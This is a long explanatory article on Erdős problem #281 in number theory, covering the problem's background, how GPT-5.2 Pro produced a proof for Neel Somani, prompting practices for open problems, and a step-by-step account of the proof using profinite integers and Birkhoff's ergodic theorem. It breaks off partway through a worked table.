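# How GPT-5.2 Pro and Neel Somani solved Erdős problem #281, and how the result was judged

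## What Erdős problem #281 asks

Erdős problem #281 is a question in number theory that Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham published in 1980. It concerns how much of the integers is left after removing a sequence of evenly spaced sets, such as the even numbers or the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. On 17 January 2026, Neel Somani, a software engineer, posted a proof that the answer is yes, written by OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.2 Pro. The mathematician Terence Tao checked the argument and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open mathematical problem, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported. Within about a day, a commenter using the name KoishiChan showed that two much older theorems together settle the question, and Tao reclassified the result.

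### The Erdős problems and what "open" means

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who wrote over 1,500 papers and posed open problems in many of them and in letters. He often offered a prize from his own pocket for a solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026), the prize might be $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars for a problem he thought important or difficult. Most of the problems are in number theory, graph theory or combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging discrete objects.

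The number #281 comes from erdosproblems.com, a website that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched in 2023. Bloom wanted a list for his own use because he struggled to keep up with which problems already had solutions and which ones people had lost sight of. He started with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when he added a comment thread under each one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site held 1,179 problems in January 2026, the month of Somani's post, and classed 483 of them as solved. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) gives a snapshot dated 17 October 2026, with 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved.

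Bloom is selective about which of Erdős's questions he includes. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered money for it. Otherwise, it usually has to make sense and be interesting on its own. Some entries are other people's questions that Erdős liked and repeated. Bloom also rewords statements he finds hard to follow, so the text on the site can differ from what Erdős wrote. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone had spent on them. A few are famous and have decades of partial results, while others had been forgotten until the website brought them back to attention.

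On the site, "open" means that Bloom and his contributors know of no solution, though one may exist. In the site's FAQ, Bloom tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem really is unsolved, and to search the literature themselves before putting serious work into it. Feng and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician looked for a published solution on the internet and failed to find one. In a chat thread by Stephan, Dillies and colleagues (2026), Yaël Dillies, a contributor to the library of computer-checked mathematics for the proof language Lean, summed up Feng and colleagues' paper as a long way of saying that "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published".

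The site's "open" label had already been wrong several times before January 2026. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, some of them years after they had been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted an AI-written proof for problem #333 that was, to the best of his knowledge, the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with #333 in a 1977 paper. So when Somani chose #281 from the open problems, the label was decent evidence that any existing solution would be hard to find, but rather weak evidence that the problem was unsolved.

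### Congruence classes, density and uncovered sets

Two integers are in the same congruence class modulo $n$ if they leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, which is called the modulus. For instance, the class "1 mod 4" includes −7, −3, 1, 5 and 9. Each modulus $n$ has exactly $n$ classes, and every integer belongs to exactly one of them. Modulo 2, the classes are the even numbers (0 mod 2) and the odd numbers (1 mod 2).

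Density measures what share of the integers a set takes up. It is the limit, as $N$ grows, of the fraction of the integers from 1 to $N$ that lie in the set, if that limit exists. The class 1 mod 4 has density 1/4, and any class modulo $n$ has density $1/n$. A set with density 0 takes up a negligible share of the integers but need not be empty. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they have density 0 because their share of the integers up to $N$ shrinks toward 0.

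For some sets the fraction never settles on a single value. Numbers whose first digit is 1 make up one ninth of the integers up to 999, more than half up to 1,999, and one ninth again up to 9,999, and the fraction keeps rising and falling this way forever. In such cases mathematicians use the upper density, the largest limiting value (here 5/9), and the lower density, the smallest (here 1/9). A set has density 0 exactly when its upper density is 0.

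If we choose one class for each of several moduli, the uncovered set consists of the integers that lie in none of the chosen classes. For example, the classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4 and 1 mod 6 cover the even numbers, the multiples of 3, the numbers 1, 5, 9, … and the numbers 1, 7, 13, …, respectively. Only 11, 23, 35, … remain. These numbers form the class 11 mod 12, so the uncovered set has density 1/12. Adding 11 mod 12 as a fifth class would leave nothing uncovered. Mathematicians call a finite collection of classes that covers every integer a covering system.

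If the list of moduli is finite, the uncovered set always has a density, which is easy to find because the pattern repeats (every 12 integers in the example). An infinite list has no such period, and Abram Besicovitch showed in 1934 that its uncovered set can fail to have a density, even when every chosen class consists of the multiples of its modulus.

### The statement

Problem #281 starts from an infinite increasing list of moduli. Suppose that, whichever congruence class one picks for each modulus, the set of integers in none of the chosen classes has density 0. For any positive tolerance, say one percent, must there be a point in the list, the same for every choice of classes, by which the classes chosen so far leave less than that share of the integers uncovered?

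In symbols, let $n_1 < n_2 < \cdots$ be the moduli and let $a = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$ be a choice of classes, with $a_i$ standing for the class $a_i$ mod $n_i$. Write $U_k(a)$ for the set of integers that the first $k$ classes leave uncovered, $U_\infty(a)$ for the set that all of them together leave uncovered, and $d$ for density. The hypothesis is

$$d(U_\infty(a)) = 0 \quad \text{for every choice } a,$$

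and the question is whether it follows that

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is a } k \text{ such that } d(U_k(a)) < \varepsilon \text{ for every choice } a.$$

The converse, that the finite condition implies the infinite one, has a short proof. Each further class can only remove integers, so $U_\infty(a)$ lies inside $U_k(a)$ for every $k$. If for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some $k$ brings the density of $U_k(a)$ below $\varepsilon$, then the upper density of $U_\infty(a)$ is also below every $\varepsilon$, so it is 0. The open question was whether the infinite condition also implies the finite one.

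### Primes and powers of 2

For some lists the answer is plain. Let the moduli be the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. If one picks 0 mod 2 and 0 mod 3, the remainders modulo 6 that survive are 1 and 5. If one picks 1 mod 2 and 2 mod 3 instead, the survivors are 0 and 4. They are different numbers, but in both cases two out of six survive. This is the Chinese remainder theorem at work: when moduli have no common factor, every combination of remainders occurs equally often, so a class modulo 3 removes exactly a third of whatever the class modulo 2 has left. The same holds for each new prime $p$, which removes the fraction $1/p$ of what remains. After the first $k$ primes the uncovered density is

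$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac13\right)\left(1-\tfrac15\right)\cdots\left(1-\tfrac1{p_k}\right),$$

whatever classes one picks.

Over the first six primes, this product falls from 0.5 through 0.33, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.21 to about 0.19, leaving exactly 5,760 of every 30,030 consecutive integers uncovered. It then falls slowly, first dropping below 0.1 at the 55th prime, 257. It still tends to 0, because the sum of the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows without limit. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some $k$ brings the product below $\varepsilon$, and the same $k$ works for every choice of classes because the choice doesn't affect the product. The same argument works for any list of moduli if no two have a common factor and the sum of their reciprocals is infinite.

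The choice of classes matters once moduli share factors. With moduli 2 and 4, for example, the classes 0 mod 2 and 0 mod 4 leave all the odd numbers, which have density 1/2, because every multiple of 4 is even. The classes 0 mod 2 and 1 mod 4 do not overlap, so they leave only 3, 7, 11, …, which have density 1/4.

When the moduli are all the powers of 2, the size of the uncovered set depends on which residue classes are chosen. Choosing 1 mod 2, 2 mod 4, 4 mod 8 and so on halves the uncovered set at each step and eventually leaves only the integer 0. Choosing 0 mod 2, 0 mod 4, 0 mod 8 and so on leaves every odd number uncovered. The hypothesis of #281 requires the uncovered set to have density 0 for every choice, so the problem does not apply to the powers of 2.

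An infinite sum of reciprocals is necessary for the hypothesis to hold, but not sufficient. The reciprocals of the powers of 2 add up to just 1, so the powers of 2 fail. The moduli 2, 4, 6, 8, … have an infinite sum of reciprocals but also fail, because the classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 4, 0 mod 6, … leave all the odd numbers. Whether a list satisfies the hypothesis depends on how its moduli share factors. Problem #281 is nontrivial when they do, because no simple product then gives the answer.

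### Why the order of the phrases matters

The hypothesis and the conclusion both contain the words "for every choice", but in different places. In the hypothesis, one fixes a choice and then uses the whole infinite list, whereas the conclusion requires a single number $k$, fixed before the choice, that works for every choice. The difficulty of the problem lies in getting from the first order to the second.

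The first $k$ moduli allow only finitely many choices of classes, $n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_k$, so at least one choice leaves the largest density of integers uncovered. Call this worst-case density $\delta_k$. Adding moduli never enlarges the uncovered set, so $\delta_k$ never increases as $k$ grows, and #281 amounts to asking whether it tends to 0.

Suppose, for example, that $\delta_k$ never falls below 1/10. Then for every $k$, some choice for the first $k$ moduli leaves at least a tenth of the integers uncovered. Contradicting the hypothesis requires a single infinite choice whose uncovered set does not have density 0. But the worst choice for ten moduli need not begin the same way as the worst choice for eleven, so it takes an argument to combine the separate bad choices for each $k$ into one infinite choice.

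Even that would not be enough, because an infinite choice of classes can leave at least a fixed positive share of the integers uncovered at every finite stage and still cover all of them in the end. The powers of 2 from 4 onward give an example. With the integers listed as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, the class chosen for the modulus 4 is the one that contains the first integer on the list, for 8 the one that contains the second, for 16 the one that contains the third, and so on. Every integer is eventually covered. Yet the first $k$ classes together cover less than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 of the integers, so more than half remain uncovered at every finite stage.

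This example is not a counterexample to #281, because the same moduli also allow the choice 0 mod 4, 0 mod 8, 0 mod 16, …, which always leaves three quarters of the integers uncovered, so the hypothesis fails. But the example does rule out the most natural approach, which is to consider one choice at a time and hope that density 0 in the limit forces small densities after finitely many congruences. A proof has to use the hypothesis for choices other than the one being considered.

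### Where the problem comes from

Erdős and Graham posed the question in *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory*, a survey of open problems. The survey is 128 pages long and includes a chapter on covering congruences, according to its catalogue entry in Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös*.

In 1950 Erdős asked whether the smallest modulus of a covering system with distinct moduli can be arbitrarily large. In a collection of problems from around 1984, he called this "my favourite problem" and offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. The record for the smallest modulus was then 24. *Covering systems*, a 2018 lecture by Balister, gives the record as 42. Bob Hough had proved in 2015 that the smallest modulus cannot be arbitrarily large. Balister also lists a question that Erdős and Graham asked in 1980, which is whether moduli between $n$ and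 $Cn$ must always leave at least some fixed share of the integers uncovered once $n$ is large.

Problem #281 had no comparable following. The 1980 survey it comes from also contains its neighbour on the site, #280, and suggested that #280 might have to wait for better sieve methods, the standard techniques for estimating how much remains after such removals. Stijn Cambie noticed that #280 as stated has a simple counterexample that needs no sieve methods. It uses the powers of 2 and a shifted version of the choice that leaves only the integer 0. The statement of #281 had no such flaw. In mid-January 2026, its entry recorded only the easy converse, the need for an infinite sum of reciprocals, and the case of moduli without common factors.

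## Getting a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro

Neel Somani is a programmer whose career has been in finance and cryptocurrency, not mathematical research. He studied computer science, mathematics and business at UC Berkeley and worked as a software engineer at Airbnb. He then became a quantitative researcher in commodities and energy markets at the investment firm Citadel. He told Voyage LA's *Rising Stars* that he left Citadel in 2022 because friends encouraged him to build something in crypto. His first project ran on the Terra blockchain, which collapsed almost immediately. Later that year he founded Eclipse to make applications on the Ethereum blockchain run faster. The company has about $65 million in venture funding, according to Founder Reports' *From Airbnb Engineer to Blockchain Founder*.

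More recently, Somani has spent most of his time on research and writing about AI. He is interested in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to guarantee that a system behaves as intended. He told Founder Reports that he wanted to know how to get "from probabilistic assurances to provable guarantees" as AI systems become more autonomous. He told Voyage LA, "I try to work on whatever is the most intellectually interesting to me."

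His more specific reason for giving open mathematics problems to a language model was to establish a baseline for how well such models could solve them, according to Çelebi (2026) in *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes*. Many other people were trying this that winter. Çelebi counted 15 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website between December and 19 January, 11 of them with credit to AI models.

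### The model

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro was the slowest and most expensive, and it could spend an hour or more reasoning before it answered. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Pro and the faster GPT-5.2 Thinking its "strongest models yet for scientific and mathematical work".

Independent testing supported this. The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose writers know the answers. The Decoder reported that the model solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%), including four that no model had solved before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the previous record of 19%. Mathematicians who read the solutions were mostly positive, though some complained of imprecise explanations. Somani thought GPT-5.2 was better at mathematical reasoning than earlier versions, but described this view as anecdotal.

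Later models overtook GPT-5.2 Pro within months, so anyone repeating Somani's experiment today would start with a much stronger model. OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and by September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom were testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems they had chosen for interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two within a budget of $300 per problem, and the four other models in the trial solved none.

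### A first success with #397

Somani's first success was with Erdős problem #397, on the weekend of 10–11 January, a week before #281. It concerns the central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose $m$ objects from $2m$. The first few are 2, 6, 20 and 70. The problem is to determine whether a product of these numbers can equal another such product in only finitely many ways, when no value of $m$ appears twice.

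The answer is no, and an explicit family of examples is enough to prove it. Here is one equality of the right kind:

$$\binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}=\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50}.$$

The small factors are 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the left and 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the right, so the left side has an advantage of 5,544/1,400 = 3.96. The last factor on the right is exactly 3.96 times the last factor on the left, which makes up the difference. This is the case $a = 2$ of a general identity. For every whole number $a \ge 2$, setting $c = 8a^2 + 8a + 1$ gives

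$$\binom{2a}{a}\binom{4a+4}{2a+2}\binom{2c}{c}=\binom{2a+2}{a+1}\binom{4a}{2a}\binom{2c+2}{c+1},$$

so there are infinitely many examples. Finding such an identity may take ingenuity, but checking it takes only algebra.

GPT-5.2 Pro produced a solution to #397 in about 15 minutes. Çelebi reports that it used several standard results, including Legendre's formula, which gives the power of a prime that divides a factorial. It also found a 2013 answer on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow in which the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies had solved a similar problem. The model's final proof differed from Elkies's and gave a more complete solution to a version of Erdős's question. But because the model had found a closely related solution while it worked, it is hard to say how much of the idea it would have found alone.

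Somani then used Aristotle, an AI tool made by Harmonic, to translate the proof into Lean. Harvey (2026) reports in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* that Tao accepted the result. Tao also described the problems AI was solving at this point as the "lowest-hanging fruit", meaning that standard techniques were enough to solve them.

### The conversation about #281

For #281, Somani published a link to his conversation with the model. He appears to have pasted in the problem as the website words it. According to one reader of the transcript, the model reasoned for 41 minutes before returning a complete proof. The proof uses ergodic theory, which studies how systems that change by a fixed rule behave on average over the long run. Somani sent no second message, so he did not point out errors, suggest a method or ask for a missing step.

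The "15 minutes" in some press reports refers to #397, not #281. Çelebi's article, which has the figure in its headline, is entirely about #397. The two are easy to confuse because the article appeared on 19 January, two days after Somani posted the proof of #281.

In his announcement on X, Somani quoted Tao's favourable verdict and wrote that he had solved the problem using only GPT-5.2 Pro, with "no prior solutions found". Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared the news the next day, including the point about prior solutions. Some people who read the transcript objected to "I've solved" because the model had done all the mathematics. Somebody else replied that knowing which problem to paste in is also a skill. Both comments seem fair as general points about claiming credit, but the division of labour here is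 unusually clear, since Somani chose the problem, ran the model and put the answer where experts would see it.

It is much less clear how many failures came before this success, because a shared transcript covers only one conversation. Somani may have given the model #281 once or ten times, and he may have tried many other problems in the same week. The 41 minutes is the length of one successful run, so it is weak evidence of how much work it usually takes to get a proof. A baseline of the kind Somani wanted would have to include the failed runs.

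### Choosing a problem

It is also unclear why Somani picked #281, though it fit Tao's earlier description of promising targets. Tao had advised that a problem Erdős stated only once, and that hardly anyone followed up, is more likely to be one of the many neglected problems that current AI tools can handle. The entry for #281 contained little beyond a few easy observations.

Other people have chosen problems differently. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, and Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge student who posted the proof of #333, began in late 2025 by giving randomly picked open Erdős problems to a free version of ChatGPT. Benjamin Grayzel, another solver, reasoned that among more than 700 open problems there had to be an easy one that nobody had tried, and he used a few rules of thumb to look for it.

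The choice of problem greatly affects the odds of success. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. The models settled 147 (30%), at up to $50 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the 68 hand-picked Erdős problems, even with six times the budget.

However, a problem's reputation for difficulty can be misleading. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol found a short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects more such problems to turn out to have easy solutions. A little-known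 problem is usually the better choice, but avoiding every famous one would be a mistake.

### Whether to let the model search the web

Web search lets a model find useful theorems, and it may reveal that someone has already solved the problem. But some users forbid it because they worry that a model will stop trying if it reads that the problem is open or that good mathematicians have failed to solve it. Scientific American reports that many mathematicians have seen this happen. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built from open research problems, also found that models tend to stop before making substantive progress.

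Price used such a ban in April 2026, when he gave GPT-5.4 Pro a 60-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. He told the model not to search the internet and ended his prompt by reminding it that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements", according to a copy that a reader posted in the discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The model reasoned for 80 minutes and returned a proof.

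There are ways to get some of the benefit of search without the discouragement. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a test on randomly sampled conjectures, split the work into passes:

- In the first pass the model could search the web. It wrote down how it interpreted the problem, what the literature contained, some candidate lemmas (smaller results that might help) and the gap that remained.
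- In the second pass the model received these notes but could not search. Its instructions were to check the notes before relying on them, and not to "infer that it is unsolvable because it is labeled open".

The second instruction matters because the notes include the problem's status in the literature, so a model that reads them can learn that the problem is open even if it isn't allowed to search.

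The case for banning search rests mostly on users' experience. The closest thing to a controlled test is in *OEIS Open*, where Adamczewski gave models access to 476,000 research papers and found that they solved no more conjectures than they did without them. This suggests that a ban does little harm on obscure problems, for which there may not be much to find. It doesn't show that search itself is harmful, and the result could well be different for a problem with a large literature.

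Banning search also makes it somewhat easier to judge whether a proof is original. However, telling a model not to search is weaker than switching the search tool off, and neither removes what the model learned in training. Anyone who bans search also has to look for earlier solutions separately, and a model may not do that reliably. *OpenFrontiers* included problems that people had already solved, and models with full internet access still failed on some of them.

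### One prompt or several

Price solved the problem about indivisible sets with a single prompt, as Somani did with #281. On another Erdős problem, #851, Price reported using more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. Follow-ups give the model more time and let the user ask it to fix a gap in the proof. They also make credit harder to assign, because a user who rejects one approach and encourages another is contributing to the mathematics.

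A user can also run the same prompt again. A model's reasoning varies between runs, so a second run may succeed where the first failed. When Adamczewski and Bloom made additional attempts on their 68 problems, they found two conjectures that the model solved in only one of three attempts. One failure is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, and even after a success, it takes more runs to estimate how often the same prompt would work.

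OpenAI used a far more elaborate prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture. It told GPT-5.6 Sol to divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel, and not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved. OpenAI also told the model to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". Sutherland thought most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort.

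It is hard to tell from one success how much of this was necessary. In *OEIS Open*, more sophisticated ways of organising the model's work succeeded no more often than a simple set-up. For someone with a ChatGPT subscription and a neglected problem, a plain prompt and several fresh attempts seem a sensible start.

### When to ask experts

Price could not judge his own result. He sent it to Barreto, who recognised its importance and notified experts. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had worked on the problem, found the model's raw output "actually quite poor". An expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then wrote a shorter version that made the main idea clearer.

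Asking early gets errors found quickly, but it shifts the work of finding them from the person using the chatbot to a few specialists. With #397, Somani reduced that work by having the proof translated into Lean, which can rule out faulty steps before anyone reads the proof. Lean does not check whether a result is new, which requires a literature search or a reader who happens to know the right theorem.

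## The proof, step by step

GPT-5.2 Pro's argument, the ergodic proof, moves the problem from the integers to the profinite integers, a larger group where the sizes of sets behave better in the limit. Okonkwo, in *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, lists the proof's main tools as Haar measure, a pointwise ergodic theorem and compactness. Haar measure assigns sizes to sets of profinite integers. The ergodic theorem shows that, for each choice of classes, the uncovered density falls to 0 as more of the listed moduli are included. Compactness then gives a single cut-off $k$ that works for every choice.

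### Why density is not enough

The proof has to connect the integers left after removing $k$ classes with those left after removing all of them. Density is poorly suited to this because it doesn't add up over infinitely many sets. Each integer alone has density 0, but the set of all integers has density 1. The same problem arises with the powers of 2 from 4 onward, where some choice of classes leaves more than half of the integers at every finite stage and none at the end.

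Besicovitch showed that the final uncovered set may not have a density. *Sarnak's Program for Erdős Sieves. Part I* (2026) gives a sieve (a rule for removing congruence classes) whose uncovered set does not even have a logarithmic density. Logarithmic density weights each integer $n$ by $1/n$, and it exists for some sets that have no ordinary density.

No notion of size on the integers can add up over infinitely many disjoint sets, stay the same when a set is shifted by 1, and give the integers total size 1. Shifting would force every single integer to have the same size. If that size were 0, the total would be 0, and if it were positive, the total would be infinite. The lecture notes *Birkhoff's ergodic theorem* include the integers with the shift $x \mapsto x+1$ as an example, but size there means the number of elements, so the total is infinite. The ergodic proof needs a total of 1, which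 the profinite integers provide.

### Building the profinite integers

An ordinary integer leaves a remainder for every modulus. A profinite integer is any consistent choice of one remainder for every modulus, whether or not it comes from an ordinary integer. Consistent means, for instance, that a profinite integer with remainder 3 modulo 4 must have remainder 1 modulo 2, because any ordinary integer that leaves remainder 3 modulo 4 is odd.

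Here are the first few remainders of three profinite integers:

| Modulus | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The integer 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| The integer −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| A new element | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The new element has remainder 0 modulo every power of 2 and remainder 1 modulo every odd number. The Chinese remainder theorem then determines its remainders modulo all other positive integers. For example, its remainder modulo 6 must be 4, because 4 is the only even number from 0 to 5 that has remainder 1 modulo 3.

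No ordinary integer has all these remainders, because 0 is the only integer divisible by every power of 2, and 0 does not leave remainder 1 modulo 3. But for any finite set of moduli, some ordinary integer has the same remainders as the new element. For example, 736 matches it for every modulus up to 8, but not for 9, where 736 leaves remainder 7.

We add profinite integers by adding their remainders, so $x+1$ is defined for every profinite integer $x$. They form a group, written $\hat{\mathbb Z}$ and also called the profinite completion of the integers. nLab's *profinite completion of a group* calls a group of this kind an inverse limit of finite groups. Here the finite groups are the remainders modulo each $n$, and "inverse limit" refers to the consistency condition.

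### Haar measure

Haar measure, written $\mu$, assigns the whole group size 1, and shifting a set does not change its size. Modulo 3, for example, the profinite integers split into three sets, with remainders 0, 1 and 2. Adding 1 carries each set onto the next, so they all have the same size, 1/3. In the same way, a congruence class modulo $n$ has size $1/n$, which is also its density in the ordinary integers. A profinite integer drawn at random according to $\mu$ is equally likely to have each of the $n$ remainders modulo $n$.

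If the sets in an infinite sequence do not overlap, the Haar measure of their union is the sum of their measures. Density does not have this property. Each ordinary integer lies in a class of measure $1/n$ for every $n$, so it has measure 0, and by addition so does the set of all ordinary integers. A statement holds for "almost every" profinite integer if the exceptions have measure 0, so it can still be false for every ordinary integer.

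Density and measure can differ greatly for sets more complicated than congruence classes. The numbers $n!+n$, which begin 2, 4, 9, 28, 125, have density 0. Yet they come arbitrarily close to every profinite integer, because $n!+n$ leaves the same remainder as $n$ for every modulus up to $n$. The set's closure, formed by adding all the profinite integers that its members approach, is therefore the whole group, which has measure 1. Demangos and Longhi (2020), in *Densities on Dedekind domains, completions and Haar measure*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the density of a set to equal the measure of its closure. The ergodic proof doesn't need such a condition because it equates density with measure only after finitely many classes, where the two are always equal.

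### Steps 1 and 2: replacing densities with a measure

Take a list of moduli $n_1 < n_2 < \cdots$ that satisfies the hypothesis of #281, and any choice of classes $a = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$. Let $C_k(a)$ be the set of profinite integers that avoid the first $k$ classes:

$$C_k(a)=\{x\in\hat{\mathbb Z} : x\not\equiv a_i \ (\text{mod } n_i)\ \text{for } i=1,\dots,k\}.$$

The first step is to show that the measure of $C_k(a)$ equals the density of $U_k(a)$, the set of ordinary integers outside the same $k$ classes. Let $L$ be the least common multiple of the first $k$ moduli. Whether a number avoids the $k$ classes depends only on its remainder modulo $L$. If $r$ of the $L$ possible remainders avoid them all, then $U_k(a)$ has density $r/L$ and $C_k(a)$ has measure $r/L$. For the classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4 and 1 mod 6, only the remainder 11 modulo 12 does so, and the density and the measure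 are both 1/12.

For step 2, let $C(a)$ be the set of profinite integers that avoid all the classes. The sets $C_1(a), C_2(a), \dots$ shrink as $k$ grows, and $C(a)$ is what they have in common. Everything in $C_k(a)$ that is not in $C(a)$ drops out at some later stage. The parts that drop out at different stages do not overlap, so their measures add up to at most 1, and the total for stages after $k$ tends to 0 as $k$ grows. Combining this with step 1 gives

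$$d(U_k(a))=\mu(C_k(a))\ \longrightarrow\ \mu(C(a)) \quad\text{as } k\to\infty.$$

So the density left uncovered at the finite stages tends to $\mu(C(a))$, and the next step is to show that this limit is 0. This takes more work because a set can contain hardly any ordinary integers and still have positive measure. For example, when the moduli are the powers of 2 from 4 onward, the choice that eventually covers every ordinary integer gives a $C(a)$ that contains no ordinary integers but has measure greater than 1/2.

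Applying the hypothesis to $a$ itself shows only that the ordinary integers in $C(a)$ have density 0. The other profinite integers in $C(a)$ could still have a large measure, and steps 3 and 4 have to rule this out.

### Step 3: Birkhoff's ergodic theorem

Suppose, for contradiction, that $C(a)$ has positive measure. Repeatedly adding 1 to a profinite integer $x$ gives the sequence $x+1, x+2, x+3, \dots$ Birkhoff's ergodic theorem determines how often this sequence lands in $C(a)$.

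The theorem concerns a space of total size 1 and a rule $T$ that moves its points without changing the sizes of sets. $T$ must also be ergodic, meaning that it carries no set of size strictly between 0 and 1 onto itself. Then, from almost every starting point, the share of time spent in a given set equals the size of that set. For example, a point that moves round a circle in equal steps, each an irrational fraction of the full circle, spends a quarter of its time in any given quarter of the circle.

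Buczolich, in *Divergent square averages and related topics*, states the theorem for averages of a function $f$ along the path of $x$. In the ergodic case, for almost every $x$,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(T^n x)=\int f\,d\mu.$$

Here $T^n x$ is the point that $x$ reaches after $n$ moves. The proof takes $T(x)=x+1$, so that $T^n x = x+n$, and lets $f$ be 1 on $C(a)$ and 0 elsewhere. The sum then counts visits to $C(a)$, and the integral is the measure of $C(a)$. So for almost every $x$,

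$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{\#\{\,1\le n\le N : x+n\in C(a)\,\}}{N}=\mu(C(a))>0.$$

The theorem applies only if $T$ satisfies both conditions. The lecture notes *Basic ergodic theory, Furstenberg correspondence principle and Sárközy theorem* define a map as measure-preserving if the points it sends into a set always have the same total measure as that set. Adding 1 has this property because Haar measure does not change under shifts.

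To see that adding 1 is ergodic, suppose that it carries a set $A$ onto itself. It then carries the part of $A$ in each class modulo $n$ onto the part in the next class, so all $n$ parts have measure $\mu(A)/n$. Knowing the remainder of a random $x$ modulo $n$ therefore doesn't change the probability that $x$ belongs to $A$. In other words, $A$ is independent of every congruence class, and so of every finite union of them. Such unions approximate $A$ arbitrarily closely, so $A$ is independent of itself. Hence $\mu(A)=\mu(A)^2$, and $\mu(A)$ is 0 or 1.

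The proof needs only one suitable $x$, which is less than the theorem provides. Without ergodicity, Birkhoff's theorem still gives a limit for almost every $x$, though the limit may vary with $x$. These limits average to $\mu(C(a))$, so some of them must be positive. Fatou's lemma, a more basic result about limits of integrals, can replace Birkhoff's theorem here.

However, $x$ usually can't be an ordinary integer. In the example with the powers of 2, the sequence starting from 0 visits 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never lands in $C(a)$. This doesn't contradict Birkhoff's theorem, because the ordinary integers have measure 0 and can all be exceptions.

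### Step 4: shifting the choice of classes

Fix one $x$ for which the limit is positive. The number $x+n$ avoids the class $a_i$ mod $n_i$ exactly when $n$ avoids the class $a_i - x$ mod $n_i$. Although $x$ may not be an ordinary integer, it has an ordinary remainder modulo $n_i$, so $a_i - x$ is an ordinary class modulo $n_i$. Calling it $b_i$ gives a new choice $b = (b_1, b_2, \dots)$ for the same list of moduli, and

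$$\{\,n : x+n\in C(a)\,\}=U_\infty(b).$$

In other words, the times at which the sequence visits $C(a)$ are exactly the integers that the choice $b$ leaves uncovered. By step 3, these integers have positive density. But the hypothesis of #281 applies to every choice, including $b$, so they must have density 0. This is a contradiction, so $\mu(C(a))=0$. Since $a$ was arbitrary, the same is true for every choice.

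The powers of 2 show what the shift does. Let $x$ be a profinite integer for which $3x$ leaves the same remainder as −1 modulo every power of 2. Subtracting $x$ from each class in the earlier choice gives the following:

| Modulus | Original class contains | Remainder of $x$ | Shifted class | Member closest to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 mod 4 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 mod 8 | 4 and −4 |
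| 16 | −1 | 5 | 10 mod 16 | −6 |
| 32 | 2 | 21 | 13 mod 32 | 13 |
| 64 | −2 | 21 | 41 mod 64 | −23 |
| 128 | 3 | 85 | 46 mod 128 | 46 |

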